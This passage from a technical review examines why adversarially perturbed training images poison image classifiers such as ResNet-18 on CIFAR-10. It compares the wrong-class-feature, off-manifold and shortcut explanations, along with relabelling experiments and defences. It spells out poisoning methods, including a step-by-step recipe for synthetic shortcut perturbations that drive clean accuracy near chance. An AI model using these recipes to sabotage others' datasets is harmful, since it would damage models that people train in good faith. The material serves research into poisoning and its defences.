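### Which pattern the networks prefer

A network trained on the fixed-target set could learn what clean cats look like from the perturbations, or it could learn that birds are called "cat". Ilyas and colleagues measured both by scoring its predictions on clean test images against the true classes and against the shifted ones. Nakkiran repeated the measurement with a ResNet-18 and only 10 PGD steps, once with a limit on the perturbation's length and once with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

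| Perturbations | Answers matching the true class (%) | Answers matching the shifted class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, length 0.5, 100 steps | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| The same, against an adversarially trained crafting model | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran, length 2.5, 10 steps | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, 8/255 per value, 10 steps | 23.7 | 40.4 |

In the top row, the network's predictions match the perturbation far more often than the visible object. Engstrom and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that PGD adds only a trace of class features by accident, since a trace should influence the predictions less than the visible object does.

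The second row is a control, with perturbations crafted against an adversarially trained model. Such small perturbations hardly change that model's predictions, so they add little to the images that predicts the target class. The photographs and labels are the same as before, but the new network learns the shifted labels from the visible objects, and its accuracy on the true classes is 5.8%, compared with 43.7% before. The useful information in the original set must therefore have come from the perturbations crafted against a standard model.

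Nakkiran's results show that the preference isn't universal. With the per-pixel limit, the visible object outweighs the perturbation, 40.4% to 23.7%, although the attack fooled the crafting model on 99.6% of the images. Perturbations with the length limit fooled a freshly trained network more often than those with the per-pixel limit (82.5% against 52.1%), and networks trained on them learned the true classes better. So a perturbation that succeeds against one model may still contain fairly weak features of the target class. The two groups' experiments differ in architecture, budget and number of steps, and the results don't show which of these matters most.

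### Renaming the labels

In August 2019, nearly two years before Fowl and colleagues' paper, Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target experiment implies a way to poison a training set. Lowering every label by one gives each perturbed photograph its correct label back. By the renaming rule described earlier, it also lowers the network's answers by one, because training treats the ten outputs alike. The original network gave the true class for 43.7% of clean test images. A network trained on the relabelled photographs should therefore give the class one below the true one for 43.7% of them, calling cats birds and dogs deer, even though all its training labels were correct.

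Nakkiran added that the method should extend to any permutation of the classes an attacker might want. However, the method depends on fixed targets. In the random-target set, bird photographs are spread across all ten labels, so no renaming would make them all "bird" again.

After renaming, the last column of the table above also predicts clean accuracy. A network that matched the shifted classes on 16.2% of the images becomes a victim network that classifies 16.2% of them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations would therefore be a strong poison, cutting accuracy from 95.3% to 16.2%, but would not take it below chance. Nakkiran's 10-step perturbations with the per-pixel limit would leave it at 40.4%. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' later finding that networks could still learn from 20-step adversarial examples with correct labels.

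Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, tested the poison directly, shortly before Fowl and colleagues did. They cited the fixed-target result as their inspiration, chose each image's target by its class, and kept the correct labels. With a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 94.62% to 15.70%. Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poisons, made with 250 steps, lowered it to 7.25%.

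For class-targeted attacks, the argument also links the relabelling test to the error patterns in Fowl and colleagues' heatmaps. The share of clean images on which a victim makes the predicted mistake equals the accuracy a network would reach after relabelling, apart from random variation between training runs. An untargeted attack spreads each class over several others, so relabelling is a separate experiment in that case.

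### Relabelling the poisons

Fowl and colleagues ran that separate experiment on their untargeted CIFAR-10 poisons. They replaced each correct label with the crafting model's prediction for the perturbed image, so a dog that the model classified as a cat was labeled "cat". One version used only the model's top prediction (a one-hot label), and the other used its probabilities for all ten classes (a softmax label). The table gives accuracies on clean test images in percent.

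| Victim | Clean training | Poisons, original labels | Poisons, one-hot relabelling | Poisons, softmax relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24 | 10.98 | 74.95 | 75.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56 | 6.25 | 78.98 | 75.69 |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68 | 7.03 | 77.72 | 73.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90 | 7.16 | 78.55 | 70.26 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31 | 6.11 | 74.33 | 69.46 |

A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images scored 6.25% on clean images, but it scored 78.98% when trained on the same poisoned images with different labels. The poisoned images were therefore still useful for learning about clean images, despite their distance from the manifold. The poisons had lowered this network's accuracy by 88 points, and relabelling recovered about 73 of them.

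The relabelled networks remain 16 to 19 points short of clean training for ResNet-18, and up to 25 points short for DenseNet-121. Distance from the manifold could explain some of this gap. So could the visible object, which still contradicts the label in every image that the attack moved successfully. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* notes another possible cause, which is that perturbations may not use a wide enough variety of the target class's features for a network to generalise perfectly from them. No one has measured how much each of these contributes to the gap.

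Fowl and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn to recognise cats without seeing one. They took the class-targeted poisons, in which each image is perturbed towards the class three places later in the list, and relabelled each image with its target class. They also removed all the photographs of cats. The only training images labelled "cat" were then aeroplanes that the attack had pushed towards "cat", yet the network learned to recognise clean images of cats. They report this result as a heatmap, without an accuracy figure.

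In the same run, removing the cat photographs also removed every image labelled "frog", because only the cats had been perturbed towards that class. With no frog features left in the perturbations, the network tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, so it had learned to associate the visible frog with "truck", the label that the perturbed frog photographs carried in training. In the full relabelled set, the perturbed cat photographs had also linked frog features to the label "frog", and that link had outweighed the visible animal's link to "truck".

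### The objection that labels leak the crafting model

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interpreted the relabelling results differently, as a case of distillation, the standard technique of training a new model to match an old model's predictions. Each prediction shows which side of the old model's decision boundaries an image lies on, so with enough predictions the new model can roughly reproduce those boundaries, even if the images are unperturbed and the predictions are wrong. On this view, a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples does well because the labels came from a good classifier, and its accuracy is weak evidence about what the perturbations contain.

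Wallace supported this with an experiment that used no perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 62.5% accuracy on the training images and 63.1% on the test images. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with the labels it had given them. A new ResNet-18, trained for 50 epochs on only these mislabelled images, scored 49.7% on the test set, almost four-fifths of the first model's test accuracy.

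The training images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network to classify MNIST's handwritten digits, with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing. The labels made no sense to a person (a dress could be an "8"), but a new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified MNIST digits with 91.04% accuracy. Adjusting the brightness statistics of the clothing pictures to match MNIST raised this to 94.5%.

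In a third example, Wallace scattered 32 points over a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network until it had memorised them all. He then moved each point across the network's decision boundary and labelled it with the network's new, incorrect prediction. A second network trained on the moved points classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, compared with the 16 expected from guessing. Because the original labels followed no pattern, the second network can only have learned the shape of the first network's boundary.

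Ilyas and his co-authors replied (Engstrom et al.) that "distillation" could mean two things. The training data might somehow transmit the old model's parameters, but this can't explain results that hold when the new network has a different architecture. Or the new network might learn the same features as the old one, which is their own hypothesis. For example, a half-trained model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that image with that label learns that green suggests "frog", which helps it classify real frogs. If adversarial perturbations used only features that are useless on natural images, the new network would learn those features and fail on the clean test set.

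Later work has shown that one network can pass a skill to another through seemingly irrelevant data, though in a more restricted setting. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a student network copied only three extra outputs, with no assigned meaning, from a teacher trained on MNIST. The student then classified over 50% of MNIST test digits correctly. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a version in which the student's training inputs are pure noise. The teacher and student start from the same initial parameters, however, whereas Fowl and colleagues' victims start from their own random parameters, and four of the five have a different architecture from the crafting model.

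Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that labels alone can specify a deep network. A handful of points can determine the boundary of a simple classifier, as in Wallace's square, but deep networks are flexible enough to fit a training set in many ways. They cite Milli and colleagues' failure to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Their strongest example is Nakkiran's set of specially built perturbations, which fool the crafting model just as reliably, but a new network trained on them doesn't learn the true classes. If agreement with the crafting model were enough, the new network should have learned them.

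### How much the SVHN control rules out

Fowl and colleagues tested the objection with images unrelated to CIFAR-10. They labelled each picture in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with their CIFAR-10 crafting model's top prediction. If the labels accounted for what a network learned, house numbers labelled "cat" or "ship" should have taught it about as much as the relabelled poisons did. The ResNet-18 victim trained on the house numbers scored 30.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.98% when trained on the relabelled poisons. The other four victims scored between 31.13% and 40.71% with the house numbers.

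Fowl and colleagues conclude that the perturbed images must contain useful features. But the control also supports part of Wallace's objection, because all five networks scored at least 20 points above chance after training on pictures of digits. And house numbers may be an especially poor way to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, found that a CIFAR-10 classifier spreads its answers on SVHN very unevenly, so that a student sees few examples of some classes. They distilled a classifier with 83.03% accuracy into a smaller network using various unrelated images:

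| Images used for distillation | Student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | With random alterations of the images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 14.38 | 47.50 |
| Random noise, balanced across the ten answers | 31.30 | 67.40 |
| SVHN | 40.46 | 72.33 |
| SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, balanced | 64.90 | 79.19 |

Any overlap between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is probably limited to a few classes and hardly matters. When Nayak and colleagues balanced SVHN with photographs from 90 CIFAR-100 classes absent from CIFAR-10, the student still reached 79.13%, and with celebrity faces it reached about 76%. These results also weaken the argument from Milli and colleagues' failure, since balanced noise was enough for the student to reach 67.40%.

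So training on unrelated images can produce about as much accuracy as training on the relabelled poisons. The comparison isn't quite fair in the other direction either, because Nayak and colleagues' students learned from the full list of probabilities, which reveals far more about a classifier than its top answer, while Fowl and colleagues' SVHN labels were top answers only. A fair control would use natural photographs from other classes, balanced across the ten answers and labelled with top answers alone. Until someone runs it, the SVHN result shows that house numbers are a poor substitute for the perturbed images, but not how much of the 78.98% comes from leaked boundaries. That share may be limited, because softmax labels contain more information about the crafting model than one-hot labels do, yet four of the five victims did worse with them.

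The fixed-target set avoids most of this problem, because its labels don't come from a trained model. Ilyas and colleagues labeled every bird "cat" under a rule they set before computing any perturbation. If they had applied these labels to unperturbed photographs, a network would have learned to call birds cats and would have scored close to zero on the true classes. With the perturbations added, and nothing else changed, they measured 43.7%. Any information from the crafting model therefore reached the new network through the pixels, in a form that helps to classify clean photographs.

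The collapse in clean accuracy depends little on whether these pixels encode properties of cats or, as Wallace could still argue, the crafting model's boundaries. A victim classifies clean cat images as birds if they contain the pattern it learned to associate with "bird", whether that pattern is a natural regularity of cat photographs or a quirk that separately trained networks happen to share.

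## Experiments that move images without adding another class's features

Relabelling doesn't change the pixels, so it can't show what would happen if the images moved just as far without gaining another class's features. Testing this requires keeping the labels correct and changing the perturbations. If the off-manifold explanation is right, accuracy on clean images should collapse whatever the perturbations contain.

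### Random noise

Random noise is the simplest substitute for an adversarial perturbation. Fowl and colleagues added noise with a budget of 8/255 to the CIFAR-10 training images. A ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images classified 90.52% of clean test images correctly, four points less than one trained on clean images. The researchers took this as a sign that adversarial examples do more than move images off the data manifold.

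Noise also moves images off the manifold, so the result rules out the simplest off-manifold explanation, that any departure of this size ruins the training set.

The noise result is weak evidence for wrong-class features, because random noise and PGD perturbations differ in more than class content. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any direction chosen beforehand. A network that responds strongly to only a few directions therefore hardly reacts to random noise, whereas PGD follows those directions. The result is also compatible with a version of the off-manifold explanation in which images must leave the manifold in a direction that networks respond to. The noise may also have been shorter than the PGD perturbations, since a perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel value is 1.7 times as long as noise drawn uniformly from the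 allowed range.

The shortcut explanation also predicts the mild loss of accuracy. Noise drawn separately for each image is unrelated to the label, so a network can't use it to fit the training set.

### Perturbations from an adversarially trained model

A closer control uses the same attack with a different crafting model. When Fowl and colleagues computed their poisons against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the ResNet-18 victim reached 81.79% on clean images, compared with 6.25% for poisons from an ordinary crafting model. VGG19 reached 85.58%, and the other three victims scored between 77.70% and 80.99%. These perturbations lowered the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy by about 13 points, three times as much as random noise did, but left it far above chance.

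Fowl and colleagues' explanation is that an attack on an adversarially trained model can add little of another class's features within the budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* supports this by measuring how large a perturbation must be to substantially change the outputs of other networks trained in the same way as the attacked one. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the size was about 32/255, four times Fowl and colleagues' budget. As this explanation predicts, Wang and colleagues' poisons, made at 32/255 against an adversarially trained model, did harm the models trained on them, although those models were adversarially trained as well.

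The off-manifold explanation can account for the same result. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved that if a model is more robust to changes off the manifold than to changes along it, its gradients with respect to the pixels lie approximately on the manifold. They confirmed in experiments that adversarially trained models are robust in this way. PGD follows the gradient, so perturbations computed against such a model may keep images close to the manifold. In that case both explanations predict little harm, so the control is not evidence for one over the other.

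Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found that adversarial examples made with robust classifiers are better at fooling other networks than those made with standard classifiers. This further complicates the first reading, because perturbations from a robust model can contain patterns that ordinary networks use. Springer and colleagues think many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers.

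To test this, they trained a network on a fixed-target set and tested it on images rebuilt so that only a robust network's features indicated the class. The network scored 21.8% to 24.4% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11.1%, but only 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10. If they are right, Fowl and colleagues' robust crafting model failed to produce strong poisons because a perturbation budget of 8/255 was too small for it, not because its features are of a separate kind.

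### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran built the closest control. He wanted perturbations that fool one network, f, without adding anything that another network could use. Besides f, he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, f₁ to f₁₀, each from its own random parameters. For an image x with true class y and target class t, he then looked for the perturbation that does the following:

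minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y), over all δ within the budget.

The first term is the ordinary targeted attack on f. The second term grows if the other ten networks become less confident in the true class. Suppose the attack makes a dog photograph bluer so that f will classify it as an aeroplane. The other networks then become less confident that it shows a dog, so the second term rises and the next step undoes much of the change. Changes that affect only f don't raise the second term, so they aren't undone in this way.

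Nakkiran checked the result on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten and repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new perturbations. All figures are percentages, and every attack used ten steps.

| Perturbation | Fools f | Fools a new network | Trained network's answers matching the true class | Trained network's answers matching the shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per value | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
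| Combined loss, 8/255 per value | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Combined loss, length 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new perturbations fool f almost as reliably as PGD perturbations do, but they hardly ever fool another network, and networks trained on them learn almost nothing about the target classes. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that architectures that learn more from the fixed-target set are also easier to fool with transferred attacks. They report that Nakkiran's result falls on the same trend line.

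By the renaming rule, the last column also gives the clean accuracy expected from training on the same images with their correct labels. For the limit of 8/255, that is 75.9% with the combined loss and 40.4% with PGD. Nakkiran didn't train on the correct labels, so these figures are derived. The two sets have the same limit, number of steps and crafting model, and differ only in the second term of the loss. Adding that term raises the expected clean accuracy by about 35 points, or 43 points under the length limit.

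Distance from the manifold can't easily explain the gap. Nakkiran designed the combined loss to remove the part of the perturbation along the manifold and keep the part pointing off it. His images should therefore be at least as far from the manifold as the PGD images, though he didn't measure the distance. The restated version, which requires a direction that networks respond to, doesn't explain the gap either, because the network f responds fully to these perturbations. It would have to require a direction that separately trained networks all respond to, and it would then include much of the wrong-class-feature explanation.

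Even Nakkiran's ordinary PGD images wouldn't bring accuracy near chance, so the comparison can't directly show why training on Fowl and colleagues' 250-step poisons leads to 6% or 7% accuracy. A direct test would apply the combined loss for 250 steps and train victim models on the resulting images with the correct labels.

### Whether the control is neutral

The second term of the loss pushes each image towards its true class, so the perturbations may contain extra dog features rather than just lack cat features. This push is weak at first because the ten networks already classify nearly all the training photographs with confidence, which leaves their loss and its gradient close to zero. The term matters only once the attack on f begins to lower that confidence. However, under the per-pixel limit each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the step is the same size however small the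 gradient is. Once the attack has fooled f, the remaining steps could mostly add features of the true class.

Tao and colleagues tested how adding features of the correct class to training images affects a network's clean accuracy. They made "hypocritical" perturbations, which lower a trained network's loss on the correct label, and kept those labels for training. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 94.62% to 61.35%, probably because the network relies on features that are much stronger in the training images than in clean ones. Extra features of the correct class therefore reduce clean accuracy, so they are unlikely to have inflated the 75.9% derived from Nakkiran's results.

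Strong dog features might also let a victim predict "dog" without using the cat features left in the image. The control would then show that a victim can ignore foreign features, not that they are absent. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also warns that some features may leak into perturbations made with the combined loss.

Tao and colleagues' result is a useful control because they trained on the correct labels throughout. With the same budget, their perturbations towards another class left only 15.70% clean accuracy, 46 points lower than their hypocritical perturbations did. This gap is hard to explain by how far the images moved. But the hypocritical perturbations still lowered clean accuracy by 33 points without involving another class, so wrong-class features can't be the only way a small perturbation damages training. The shortcut explanation accounts for this loss, since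 the strengthened features make the training labels easy to predict.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated Nakkiran's experiment, got the same result, and found another difference between his perturbations and ordinary ones. Adversarial test images made with a budget of 16/255 were altered in ways typical of training (flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes). After these changes, the attacked network still assigned 95.1% of the ordinary PGD images to the target class. For images made with the combined loss, this figure fell from 98.1% to 3.9%, and 85.7% of them returned to their original class.

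Victims usually train with alterations of this kind, so a perturbation that stops working when the image is altered may be a poor clue to the label. In that case, the shortcut explanation would also predict good clean accuracy, and Nakkiran's control couldn't distinguish it from the wrong-class features explanation. The argument against distance still holds, because flipping both the poison and the original doesn't change the distance between them.

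### Changes to the victim's training

Other experiments keep the poisons and change how the victim model is trained on them. Fowl and colleagues tested several defences on their class-targeted poisons, and Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (*The Devil's Advocate*, 2023) tested an overlapping set of defences on poisons made with the same method. Both used ResNet-18 victims and a budget of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

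| Change | Fowl and colleagues | Dolatabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25 | 7.86 |
| Random noise | 6.55 | |
| Cutout (blanks out part of each image) | 8.11 | 9.73 |
| CutMix | 10.09 | 7.45 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94 | 8.87 |
| Conversion to grayscale | | 9.57 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 15.86 | 30.09 |
| DP-SGD | 24.61 | |
| Median filter | | 57.16 |
| JPEG compression | | 83.44 |
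| Adversarial training | 83.01 | |
| Diffusion purification | | 90.71 |

Adding random noise during training doesn't test the off-manifold explanation, because all three explanations predict that noise won't help. The noise spreads the training images over a wider region, but that region doesn't include the clean originals. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the adversarial perturbation, so adding noise of the same length puts a poison about 1.4 times as far from its original as it was before. The noise also changes the strength of the perturbation's own pattern by only about 2%. As predicted, Tao and colleagues found that noise raised clean accuracy by less than two points.

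DP-SGD, a training method developed for privacy, limits how much any one image can influence a training step and adds noise to the step. It raised accuracy to 24.61%, though it often lowers accuracy on clean training data. Each explanation is consistent with some recovery when a network fits its training images less closely, so this result doesn't favor one over another.

The much larger recovery under adversarial training doesn't identify the cause of the failure either. With a budget of 8/255, adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood that includes the clean original, so it should work whatever the cause. The result does show that a network can still learn a lot from the poisoned photographs. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reached 85.18% accuracy when the training images were clean and 84.18% when they were class-targeted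 poisons.

In a more informative experiment from the same work, Tao and colleagues made poisons with perturbations of length up to 0.5 and varied the budget of the adversarial training. A budget of about 0.25 worked best against the class-targeted poisons. PGD perturbations are generally close to the maximum length, so many of the clean originals probably lay outside the neighbourhood that this training covered. The victim still recovered, which suggests that weakening its reliance on the perturbation is enough. An off-manifold account could also explain the recovery, because training that pushes decision boundaries away from the first half of the path to the clean image may keep them away from the rest.

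Stopping the training early gives stronger evidence against the off-manifold explanation. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of victim networks trained on these poisons peaked at 67.13% on average, although the same runs ended at 7.86%. The images and labels were the same throughout, so a network can learn to classify clean images from displaced ones. The networks apparently learned from the visible objects first and came to rely on the perturbations later. Choosing when to stop requires clean test images, which limits early stopping as a defence but doesn't affect this argument.

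Accuracy peaked at only 22.72% during training on the synthetic patterns that Yu and colleagues designed as pure shortcuts. Networks seem to learn those patterns almost immediately but take longer to learn the regularities in adversarial perturbations. The delay could arise because adversarial perturbations contain varied, natural-looking features, but an arbitrary pattern could also take longer to learn if it were merely less consistent.

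### Compression and purification

JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the perturbation. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, victim models trained on compressed poisons reached 83.44% accuracy, against 84.99% for those trained on compressed clean images. Compression also changes the photograph itself, since it lowered the accuracy from clean training by nearly ten points. The compressed poisons were therefore still some distance from the original images, even though most of the harm was gone. Like the random-noise result, this is evidence against distance alone as the explanation, but it does not count against the wrong-class-feature or shortcut explanations.

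The weaker treatments help to narrow down what the harmful pattern is. Removing colour left accuracy at 9.57%, so the pattern doesn't depend on colour. The same treatment raised accuracy to 92.09% for Huang and colleagues' unlearnable examples, which apparently do depend on it. Gaussian smoothing also failed to restore accuracy, but it was mild enough that training on smoothed clean images still gave 94.33%. The median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, damaged clean images more but recovered far more accuracy on the poisons. These results don't show whether the pattern resembles another class.

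Diffusion purification looks like a direct test of the off-manifold explanation, because it tries to move images back among natural ones. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. Dolatabadi and colleagues added enough noise to each poison to hide the perturbation but not the visible object, then used the model to remove the noise. Victims trained on the purified poisons reached 90.71% accuracy on clean images, about the same as the 90.16% reached by victims trained on clean images purified the same way.

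However, purification also replaces the perturbation's content. When the model rebuilds a dog from a noisy image, it fills in detail that suits a dog and drops any cat features or arbitrary code, so all three explanations predict a recovery. Even a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, brought accuracy to 86.55%. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the diffusion model on the adversarial poisons themselves, accuracy reached only 35.09%, presumably because the model had learned to reproduce the perturbations along with the photographs. The same approach worked better on six other kinds of poison, with accuracies from 60.16% to 75.62%.

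Later purifiers come closer to the accuracy of clean training, but they don't change the argument. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes a network that separates most of the perturbation from the image, and reports accuracy about six points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *BridgePure* (2024) reports accuracies on Fowl and colleagues' poisons of 83.22% for the autoencoder, 81.82% for adversarial training and 90.76% for Dolatabadi and colleagues' method, compared with 94.01% for clean training.

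BridgePure learns to reverse a particular kind of poisoning from pairs of clean and poisoned images. On the adversarial poisons, it reached 92.91% with 4,000 pairs but only 86.81% with 500. On seven of the eight other poisons tested, it reached at least 93.31% with 500 pairs. Adversarial perturbations are thus harder to infer from a few examples than most, as one would expect if they vary with the content of the image. This is some evidence that the perturbations aren't a simple code for each label, though it doesn't show that they contain natural features.

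### Mixing in clean images

A small share of clean images prevents the collapse. Fowl and colleagues replaced part of the poisoned set with clean images, then compared networks trained on this mix with networks trained on only the clean images. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Clean share of the training set | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, with poisons | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, with poisons |
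|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

Adding 45,000 poisoned images to 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy by three percentage points. When a larger share of the training data was clean, the poisoned images made almost no difference or lowered accuracy slightly. Fowl and colleagues conclude that a victim would do about as well by throwing the poisoned images away.

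All three explanations fit these accuracies, though the off-manifold explanation does so most simply. If perturbed images teach nothing about clean ones, adding them should leave accuracy where it was, and it nearly does. Perturbed images could also teach wrong associations without 45,000 of them overwhelming the 5,000 clean images, because the visible object goes with the correct label in both parts of the set, while cat features go with "cat" in one part and "dog" in the other. Using the visible object therefore helps a network fit both parts. The network could also learn that unusually strong cat features on a dog-shaped animal mean "dog", and treat features of normal strength normally. Under the shortcut explanation, the network can use the perturbation where there is one and the photograph elsewhere. The pattern of the remaining errors would be a better test than accuracy, since only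 the wrong-class features explanation predicts that they should still tend to follow the attack's class changes in reverse.

Newer attacks show the same sensitivity to clean data. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) strengthened adversarial poisoning by altering images more heavily during crafting. When 5% of the training data was clean, models still reached 82.1% accuracy with targeted poisons and 84.2% with untargeted ones. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents an attack designed for partly poisoned sets, countering what it describes as a common belief that 20% clean data neutralises such attacks. The protection from clean data therefore does not generalise to all perturbed images.

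It also matters which classes the clean training images come from. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues poisoned every training photograph of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others clean. The network's accuracy on clean photographs of the 50 people was 8%, compared with 86% without poisoning. Nearly all the training images were clean, but they didn't protect the classes whose own images were all poisoned. An off-manifold explanation must therefore hold separately for each class.

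## Experiments with perturbations that predict the label but mean nothing on clean images

The controls so far were attempts to remove class features from the perturbations. A different experiment tests the shortcut explanation by adding patterns that predict the label but resemble no natural class. If these patterns lower clean accuracy as much as adversarial perturbations do, the drop doesn't require wrong-class features.

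### Fitting a linear model to the perturbations

Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model to the perturbations alone. The model computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. It correctly classified 91.5% of the untargeted adversarial perturbations and 100% of the class-targeted ones, but only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images when fitted to those instead. All three accuracies were measured on the data used for fitting, but the model had the same number of weights each time, so its flexibility doesn't explain the gap.

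The result doesn't depend on the crafting model's usual activation function either. Most image networks use ReLU, which makes the whole network piecewise linear, and this could have made the perturbations simple. When Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function, the linear model still fitted 92.7% of the untargeted perturbations and 100% of the targeted ones.

A network can learn a pattern this simple instead of the content of the photograph. Once the network predicts the training labels confidently, its loss is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would change it further. If a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to predict the labels confidently, training does little to teach the network what a dog looks like. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) likewise argues that the easier the perturbations are to separate by a linear rule, the more a network relies on them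 and ignores the image.

A linear model can predict labels well from the perturbations whether they are an arbitrary code for the label or features of the wrong class. If every dog photograph had cat features added, for example, those features would let a linear model predict "dog". Untargeted attacks push dog photographs towards several classes, but they probably also weaken the dog features in each photograph, which would also help a linear model predict the label.

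Victim models train on whole images, in which the perturbation is much harder to pick out. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues fitted linear models to Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted adversarial poisons, using either the perturbations alone or the perturbed images. The models fitted 100% of the perturbations but only 62.40% of the perturbed images, not far above the 53.94% for clean images. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) gives theorems implying that a linear network can learn a poisoned dataset, and proposes detecting poisons by testing for this. Adversarial poisons seem to be at least a partial exception.

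### Synthetic shortcuts

To test whether an arbitrary pattern is enough, Yu and colleagues generated perturbations from random numbers, without using a neural network or looking at the photographs. For CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

1. For each class, pick a random corner of a 25-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner for its class, using a different random spread for each class.
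3. Turn each of the point's 25 coordinates into a patch of 8 by 8 equal pixels, arrange the patches in a grid, and crop the grid to the size of the image.
4. Scale the result to a length of at most 1.30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and add it to the image.

The whole set takes less than three seconds to generate, compared with over an hour for adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained on the synthetic set scored 13.54% on clean images. Yu and colleagues compare this with 19.93% for error-minimising noise, described below, and 6.25% for adversarial examples. Their other networks trained on the synthetic set scored 10.6% (DenseNet-121), 14.9% (ResNet-50) and 28.3% (VGG-11). So a pattern with no connection to natural images can cause most of the drop in clean accuracy, even when the perturbation's length is below the 1.74 that the usual budget allows.

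To work as a poison, a pattern has to survive the random crops and flips used in training as well as predict the label. Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient, but one of their own tests shows that this is too strong. When they gave every pixel value its own coordinate instead of using patches, the perturbations were still linearly separable, but clean accuracy stayed high. They had trained the victim models with random crops and flips, which disturb a fine pattern more than a coarse one.

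A fine pattern can still stop a network from learning to classify clean images if all the images in a class share it exactly. When Huang and colleagues drew random noise separately for each image, the network still learned to classify clean images. When they drew the noise once per class and added it to every image in that class, the network stopped learning anything useful after about 15 epochs. The noise came from the same range in both cases, so the images moved about equally far from the originals. This is further evidence against distance from the manifold as the cause, because the only change was that the noise predicted the label.

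### Error-minimising noise

An adversarial attack normally raises a network's loss on the correct label. Huang and colleagues did the reverse, choosing both the network's parameters and the perturbations to make that loss small:

minimise over θ and δ the average of L(θ, x + δ, y), with every δ within the budget.

In practice, they alternated between training a new network on the perturbed images for ten steps and adjusting each perturbation with up to 20 gradient steps to lower the loss. They stopped when the network misclassified fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. The idea was that a later network would learn nothing from an example whose loss was already near zero.

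A ResNet-18 trained on Huang and colleagues' perturbed images scored 19.93% on clean CIFAR-10, or 16.42% when every image in a class had the same perturbation. Their method involves no other class, so wrong-class features are an unlikely cause of the low accuracy. Tao and colleagues' hypocritical perturbations also lowered the loss on the correct label, but clean accuracy was still 61.35%. Tao and colleagues used a network already trained on clean images, so their perturbations probably strengthened features that clean images share. Huang and colleagues trained their network together with the perturbations, so the perturbations could become any pattern that predicts the label.

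### Where accuracy settles

If a poison's perturbations predict the label but mean nothing on clean images, classifiers trained on it should score around chance on clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 in the same set-up, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Two of the poisons added the same perturbation to every image in a class. Clean accuracy was 10.03% when the perturbation was random noise and 10.32% when it was a pattern of four randomly coloured blocks, both almost exactly the 10% expected by chance.

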